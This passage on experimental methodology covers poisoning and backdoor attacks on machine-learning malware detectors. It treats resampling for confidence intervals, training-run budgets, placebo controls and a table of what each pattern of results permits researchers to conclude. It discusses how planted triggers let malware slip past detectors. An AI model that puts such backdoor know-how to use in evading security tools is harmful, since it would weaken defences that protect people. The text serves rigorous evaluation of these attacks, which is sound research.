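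Resampling by family accounts for this. The researcher draws ten families at random from the ten, allowing repeats, and recalculates the poison effect using all the files of each family drawn. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the results gives an interval for the effect. The interval can be wide even for a large collection if a few families dominate it, as 13 of the 400 families did in the Jigsaw Puzzle data.

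Sometimes it is better to resample blocks of time than families. For example, if a new compiler changes many families in the same month, the results for their files will again be correlated, and the researcher should resample whole months. Four cutoffs are too few to estimate reliably how results vary between periods, so showing all four results is more informative.

Dhar and colleagues also warn about uncorrected multiple comparisons and about small samples, which exaggerate detected effects. An experiment with four cutoffs, several lags and dozens of families involves so many comparisons that some results may look striking by chance. Naming the main comparison in advance, such as the poison effect three months after each cutoff, reduces this risk.

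### The cost and a cheaper version

The full design requires

2 training sets × 3 versions × 5 seeds × 4 cutoffs = 120 training runs

The runs would take five days on one machine at an hour each, or about four months at a day each, the limit that Justen and colleagues set for each search. This number of runs is not extreme for small models. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) trained 100 pairs of clean and poisoned models to study gradient matching.

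A cheaper version drops the placebo and uses three seeds and two cutoffs:

2 training sets × 2 versions × 3 seeds × 2 cutoffs = 24 training runs

An experiment with three seeds, two cutoffs and no placebo is enough to detect a large poison effect and to see roughly how drift changes it. Without the placebo, a small effect might come from the extra files alone, and three seeds give a poor estimate of the variation between runs. If the results differ between the two cutoffs, the experiment can't show which is more typical. Someone who only wants to know whether the poison works on later malware can also drop the whole-period set, but then can't tell how many baseline misses are due to drift.

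*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) compares adding a text to the training data with giving a patient a treatment. Training a new model for each text, with a coin toss to decide whether to include it, is like a randomised trial. A test that needs less computation trains one model on a random selection of many texts, but each text can then affect the results for the others. The test that needs the least computation uses an existing model, so the texts in its training data may also differ in date or topic from those outside it. The paper proposes corrections for both problems, but these depend on assumptions, for instance that no single text changes the model much.

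In a poisoning experiment, a researcher could similarly plant ten backdoors in one detector, each for a different malware family, and train once instead of ten times. But one backdoor might strengthen or weaken another.

Comparing a poisoned detector with a clean one from another study would need no extra training, but the comparison could mislead because the two would probably differ in more than the poison. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* attributes conflicting rankings of intrusion detectors to the way the studies ran their tests, not to the algorithms. One comparison ranks random forests first, with 99.9 per cent accuracy against 98 per cent for neural networks, while two others rank different neural networks first.

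### What each pattern of results allows

In the table, "earlier-only" and "whole-period" refer to the training set. A difference counts only if it holds across seeds and its confidence interval, computed by resampling families or months, excludes zero.

| Result | Permitted conclusion | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The raw success rate is high, and there is no clean counterpart | Triggered malware gets past this detector | Whether the poison, the trigger, drift or a weak detector is responsible |
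| The clean detector misses much more plain malware with earlier-only than with whole-period training | Drift causes many of the baseline misses | Which form of drift is responsible |
| The clean detector misses much of the plain malware with both training sets | The detector is weak on these files | Whether more recent data would help, since only part of the whole-period set is recent |
| The clean detector catches plain malware but misses it with the trigger | The trigger disguises malware without any poison | Whether poison would matter with a weaker trigger |
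| The poisoned detector misses far more triggered malware than the clean and placebo versions, with both training sets | The poison works on later malware, and up-to-date training data do not prevent it | Whether the backdoor would survive further retraining |
| The placebo and poisoned versions both miss more than the clean one, by similar amounts | Adding the files causes the errors, and the trigger in them contributes little | Whether other harmless files would have the same effect |
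| The poison effect is smaller with earlier-only training, and the clean detector misses many more triggered files | Drift has left fewer files for the poison to affect | Whether the backdoor has also weakened, unless the success rate on files the clean detector catches is known |
| The poison effect is smaller with earlier-only training, and the clean detector misses about as many triggered files as with whole-period training | The backdoor is weaker when the training data are older | Why it is weaker |
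| The poison effect is larger with earlier-only training | The poison does more harm when the training data are older | Whether later malware lies closer to the boundary, or the detector lacks recent examples that would counteract the poison |
| The poisoned detector also misses more plain malware than the placebo version | The poison harms detection of malware without a deliberately added trigger | Whether the harm is general, or some of the malware contains the trigger by chance |
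| The poison effect is positive at some cutoffs and negative at others | The effect depends on the period | Which period is typical |
| The interval for the poison effect includes zero | None | Whether the attack fails or the experiment is too small to detect its effect |
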